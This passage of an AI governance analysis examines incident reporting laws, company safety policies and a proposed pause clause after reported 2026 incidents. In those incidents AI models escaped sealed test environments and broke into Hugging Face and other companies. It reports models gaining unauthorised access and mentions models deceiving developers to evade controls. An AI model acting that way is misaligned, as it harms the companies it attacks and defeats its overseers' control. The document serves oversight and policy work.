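All five commitments concern a company's own operations. An auditor might ask whether its client could repeat a competitor's mistake, but the dated commitments don't require it to. The companies also haven't agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Basu (2026) summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

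The accord could still help a company respond to an incident elsewhere. A developer with a standing safety team and written minimum standards can compare those standards with a competitor's failure on the first day, without first having to work out what its own practices are.

The US government has also taken steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. American officials could learn through a hotline of a serious failure at a Chinese developer, but American companies would learn of it only if the officials passed the warning on.

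### What the law requires

Incident reporting laws put firmer duties on the developer that has the incident, but they do much less to inform other developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice adds deadlines for companies that signed it.

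| Law | Who receives the report | How fast | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Whatever the office includes in its annual reports |
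| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Nothing guaranteed |

Confidentiality may encourage frank reports, as INPO argued about its nuclear inspections, and publishing a security flaw early can help attackers. But a yearly summary is too slow to serve as a warning. A developer relying on California's summaries could not have read about a July 2026 incident before January 2027, and might not have learned which contractor or software was involved.

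Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the rules define one. SB 53 covers a model escaping its developer's control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that SB 53 did not require a report, although the deception category could support the opposite view. The EU code more clearly covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and gives developers five days to make a first report on one.

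The EU code can also require a signatory to review its safety framework after another developer's incident. A signatory agrees to reassess its framework if it has reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. One reason the code gives is a serious incident or near miss, involving the signatory's models or similar ones, that suggests at least one of its own models poses an unacceptable risk. Another company's model could count as similar.

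How much this requires is uncertain. The company itself judges whether an incident is relevant to its own models, and it could quickly decide that its test environments are different. It also doesn't have to search past records when it reassesses its framework, although Anthropic found its three incidents through such a search. Still, a signatory that ignored a highly relevant incident would struggle to justify this to the AI Office, and none of the company policies would force it to give such a justification. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign.

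### Applying the texts to July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. No similar incident was yet known at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The texts would have required a developer in that position to do the following.

| Text | Position in July 2026 | What a bystander had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | In force, for Anthropic | Nothing at once; perhaps discuss the incident in its next Risk Report |
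| OpenAI's framework | In force, for OpenAI | Nothing, when Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In force, for members | Possibly share what it knew |
| SB 53 | In force | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | In force, for signatories | Reassess its safety framework if the incident cast doubt on its own models |
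| White House Accord | Not yet signed | Nothing, even if it had been |
| Paris Call | Not yet signed | Nothing definite, even if it had been |

By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents of its own. If those incidents were reportable, the EU code would have given it until about 29 July to tell the AI Office, and SB 53 would have given it until about 8 August to tell California. Its public announcement on 30 July came slightly after the EU deadline and well before the Californian one.

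None of those deadlines would have protected the UK AI Security Institute, whose test ran from 25 to 28 July. Even if New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would not have passed until 27 July, and the report would have gone to an office in New York. The institute needed a direct message from Anthropic within a day, and no known text required one.

Google DeepMind and xAI, which announced neither a review nor a pause that summer, are not known to have broken any promise. The EU code may have required them to reassess their frameworks, but they could have done so privately, because signatories answer to the AI Office and don't have to announce the result.

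## How could a promise to pause after another developer's incident be made to work?

An incident-triggered commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated kind of incident happens. For one to work, AI developers have to agree on what counts as an incident, which work stops, when it can restart, who checks, and what happens to a developer that refuses. Developers will never have to act if the terms are too loose, and they will have a reason to hide their incidents if the terms are too strict.

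In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early scheme for developers to pause together. Most proposals since July 2026 concern the overall pace of AI development more than the response to one incident. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, for instance, asked only for the option to slow down later.

Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. OpenAI tightened its test environments and held back its largest training run after the incident, so following this principle would be demanding. But a company that accepted it would still need to know which future incidents were covered and what it had to do about them.

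### What sets it off

A promise to pause only after serious harm would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar tendencies could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A promise that applied only after harm on that scale would come too late.

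A trigger such as "any safety failure" would be met too often. Models misbehave in tests all the time, often because testers are trying to make them, so developers would soon learn to ignore it.

A more practical trigger would describe what the model did, such as reaching the internet from an environment meant to be sealed or entering someone else's computer system without permission. Investigators can check for both in computer logs without estimating the harm. This trigger would cover the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It would leave out Kimi K3, which found its answers on a website the testers had permitted.

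Someone also has to declare that the trigger has been met. The developer involved knows the most about the incident but has the most to lose, and it may have no procedure for telling anyone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September 2026 that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and was not the only company without one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A government could make the declaration instead, but US officials have been reluctant to slow development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not.

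Letting several parties raise the alarm, including victims and outside testers, would be safer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The models had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If other developers only have to search their records after an alarm, a false alarm does little damage.

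### What stops, and until when

A promise to pause would work better if it defined the work by its risk, as any activity in which a model can run code or use tools in an environment that may have the weakness behind the incident. A promise to stop "training" would cover a lot of harmless work and miss the tests in which the July incidents happened. If the promise covered only tests, a developer could keep training the same model in an environment with the same faulty connection.

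A pause of fixed length is easy to check, but a developer could wait it out without repairing anything. A pause until models are "safe" could last indefinitely. The list of repairs for the Babcock and Wilcox reactors in 1979 avoided both problems by tying restart to specific repairs.

For AI, evidence about a repaired environment is easier to collect than evidence about a model's behaviour. If a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Anthropic found incidents in roughly one in 23,500 past runs, so it would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to show that the rate had fallen. By contrast, an engineer can check in minutes whether a supposedly sealed environment has an internet connection.

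That check would have caught the fault in Irregular's tests but not the flaw behind the Hugging Face break-in. Before restarting, a developer should therefore also run a supervised drill in which a model tries to get out and staff confirm that the monitoring system detects the attempt.

### Who checks

Amodei's main proposal for verification is to embed outside evaluators in each company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's version, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. By November, Amodei had reported that evaluators had started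 work at Anthropic.

Evaluators like these could have confirmed the summer's training pauses as they happened, for instance by checking which jobs were running on the companies' computers. The evaluators would also make an incident harder to hide.

Outside evaluators' independence is less certain if the company chooses them and can dismiss them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, said that outside auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until developers settled and published their commitments (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Fixed terms for evaluators would help, as would requiring a company to publish its reasons if it ends an evaluator's access early.

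### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, so verification can fail if employees are afraid to talk to them. That became a concern around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to examine the incident.

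OpenAI said the three dismissed researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

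Korbak gave a different account, saying OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

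Writing to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said they had stayed within their job mandates. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. METR had already published its report in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent its publication. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. If so, even a careful employee could have misjudged what to share. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now tell an evaluator less if they don't know what they are allowed to share.

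A promise that relies on evaluators should therefore include written rules about what employees must tell the evaluators and what they must withhold. It should also protect employees who follow those rules, and give evaluators direct access to records so that the evaluators don't depend on one contact.

### If a developer refuses

A voluntary promise has little force if breaking it has no consequences. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits as a reason to doubt AI developers' commitments.

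Each developer could pay a deposit that it loses if an independent monitor finds that it broke the promise. Rivals could also refuse to work with a developer that did, but a joint boycott might break competition law.

Governments have stronger tools. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that governments could hold companies responsible for the risks their technology creates, or restrict the electricity and water available to data centres. Even the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members had strong reasons to police one another, seems to have needed a regulator's backing.

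Fear of lawsuits could also add some pressure. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI regulations.

### Why a developer might stay silent

Every promise of this kind depends on someone disclosing the first incident. The more a disclosure costs, the stronger the incentive to conceal.

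Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into another company, which hasn't noticed. If the developer discloses the incident and stops work, the delay costs it $10 million. If its five rivals all continue, falling behind them costs it another $15 million. If it conceals the incident, it has a 20% chance of being found out and paying a $60 million penalty, so concealment costs $12 million on average.

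| What happens after disclosure | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops alone | $25 million | $12 million | Conceal |
| All five rivals stop too | $10 million | $12 million | Disclose |
| Four rivals stop and one continues | $13 million | $12 million | Conceal |
| The developer stops alone, but only a quarter of its work | $6.25 million | $12 million | Disclose |

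The third row assumes that each rival accounts for an equal share of the lost ground, and the last row assumes that both costs shrink in proportion to the work that stops.

A joint halt can therefore make disclosure cheaper than concealment, but in this example concealment becomes cheaper again if even one rival carries on. With a narrow stop, disclosure is cheaper even if no rival joins in. Better detection also encourages disclosure. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, concealment would cost $30 million on average, and the developer would disclose even if it had to stop all its work alone.

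Real companies consider more than these costs. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July 2026 even though the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. It may have done so out of principle, or because it expected to benefit from looking honest. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

A joint halt also gives rivals a reason to discourage disclosure. If stopping costs each of the five rivals $10 million, one developer's disclosure costs them a total of $50 million. They might respond by excluding that developer from shared research, or by making clear that they would rather not hear about minor incidents. If this pressure added just $3 million to the cost of disclosure, concealment would again be cheaper.

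A developer that is behind may want a halt. If stopping cost it $4 million but it gained $9 million because the leaders stopped too, it would come out $5 million ahead by reporting a trivial incident of its own or exaggerating another developer's. The temptation would be greater if the halt applied only to the most capable models, because the trailing developer could keep training while the leaders waited.

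### A graded promise or a general halt?

Under a graded promise, developers share the facts of an incident, search their own records for the same weakness, and stop only the affected kind of work if they find it or cannot rule it out. A general halt requires every developer to stop all its most advanced training as soon as one of them has a serious incident.

| | Graded promise | General halt |
|---|---|---|
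| First response | Search past records | Stop training |
| Who stops work | Developers that may share the weakness | Every developer |
| Cost of a false alarm | Staff time | Weeks of training at every company |
| Reason to hide an incident | Weaker, because less work stops | Weaker only if nearly all rivals stop |
| Main danger | A developer clears itself too easily | Developers suppress reports or refuse to join |

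The graded promise suits incidents like those of July 2026 because their causes differed and developers could search their own records for similar ones. The search would also give everyone useful information, whereas developers could halt and resume work without checking anything.

A general halt is easier to justify when nobody knows what caused the incident and the next one could be catastrophic. Some clinical holds on gene therapy trials rest on similar reasoning, but AI developers have no regulator that can see all their plans and clear each developer to restart. They would also face much greater legal risk if they agreed to a general halt among themselves.

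### Competition law

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by their actual effects on competition. A promise by rivals to slow their work could look like an agreement to give customers worse products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter developers even from beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing. According to an article in Lawfare, this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

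Developers that coordinate a pause risk being sued. On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably.

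Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by October asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". The phrase implies that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors.

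Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be writing the rules for everyone.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. Developers could, for example, describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it intended to challenge the agreement. In March 2026, Lawfare also proposed official guidance that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason.

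Even then, a court might not count safety in the agreement's favour. One of the Chamber's experts noted that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In that case the Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Another expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

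European law offers even less certainty. Constantin reported that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors applies to sustainability standards.

These problems favour the graded promise. A developer that searches its own records after a rival's incident isn't agreeing to slow down, and it can share how a model escaped without revealing release dates or computing plans. Each developer could also publish its own promise instead of signing a joint one. This would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because the lawsuit relies heavily on public statements. A business review letter would still be worth having.

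### China and open-weight models

Another objection is that American restraint would help developers in China, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put advanced capabilities beyond any company's control. The invented costs above partly support this objection, because a single rival that continues can make concealment cheaper than a joint halt.

The objection is much weaker against a records search, which gives competitors almost no advantage. A short stop to repair a test environment also sets a developer back little compared with a general slowdown. And the developer benefits even if nobody else does the same, because its own models become less likely to break into another company.

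Wider agreements would need governments. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei thinks the most feasible international deal would be a ban on certain narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects common testing before release to be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself and then a full pause. An agreement to share the facts of serious incidents would probably be among the easier deals, because it would not require any country to slow down.

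If a model that people had already downloaded turned out to have a dangerous weakness, its developer could stop its own work and warn users, but it could not recall the model or make them stop using it. A promise to pause after an incident therefore reduces the risk only from developers that make it and from others that choose to act on their warnings.

### False alarms and delayed safety work

Suppose developers receive twelve alarms a year, and three of them reveal a weakness that other developers share. If each alarm stopped all advanced training for two weeks, developers would lose 24 weeks a year, 18 of them without finding a shared weakness. They would probably abandon the promise. Under a graded promise, developers would lose only the time spent searching when an alarm revealed no shared weakness.

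Promises to pause after another developer's incident could easily lead to frequent pauses. Fortune reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. If every developer had paused after each incident, they would all have stopped twice in about two months.

A pause can also delay work that makes AI safer. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of more powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so they could make good use of extra time. But they can't learn from the models if a pause prevents them from running them.

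If a pause exempted all safety research, a developer could continue much of its ordinary training by describing it as an attempt to make a model behave better. A narrower exemption could cover only the work needed to find and repair the fault, done where an outside evaluator can watch. Other safety research could continue wherever the suspected weakness was absent.

### A model clause

A short promise could read as follows.

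1. This clause applies if an AI model reaches the internet from an environment meant to be sealed, or enters another party's computer system without permission.
2. Within 24 hours of finding good evidence of this, the developer will tell the other signatories, everyone who tests its models and an independent monitor how it happened. It will name the contractors and software involved, but may withhold details that would help attackers.
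3. Within three days of that warning, every other signatory will search its records for the same weakness and tell the monitor the result.
4. A developer that finds the weakness, or cannot rule it out, will stop all work in which models run code or use tools in the affected kind of environment. It may continue work needed for the repair if the monitor can watch.
5. Work may restart once the monitor has tested the repair. The monitor must do so within five days of a request.
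6. The monitor will publish which signatories searched, stopped and restarted. A signatory that breaks this clause will lose its deposit.

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all adopted this clause before July 2026.

| Date | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its models to the break-in and announced it, but published its full technical report on 26 August | A technical warning from OpenAI by 21 July |
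| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents | A completed search at all four other developers by 24 July |
| 25 July | AISI began its test | A warning from Anthropic to AISI, Irregular and the other developers by that day |
| 28–29 July | AISI shut down its test, and Irregular told OpenAI about a second incident | A search by the other developers for the fault in Irregular's tests by 28 July |
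| 30 July to 5 August | Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents | A public record of who had searched and who had stopped |

The largest difference would probably have been at AISI. Anthropic would have had to warn AISI, at about the time the test began, about Mythos 5, the model that took most of the actions against real targets. AISI might still have gone ahead with the test, since it already knew about OpenAI's incident, but it would have had a much more specific reason to restrict the model's internet access.

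Google DeepMind and xAI would have had to search their records and let the monitor publish that they had done so. If they found nothing, they could have kept working. Anthropic would have had to stop much the same work as it did, but the monitor would have checked the repairs. OpenAI would have learned about the second incident only about a day sooner.

The clause might also have applied before the break-in, because the unauthorised internet access that one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May would have triggered the 24-hour deadline. A warning and a repair at that point could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the team had recognised the access as an incident and reported it.
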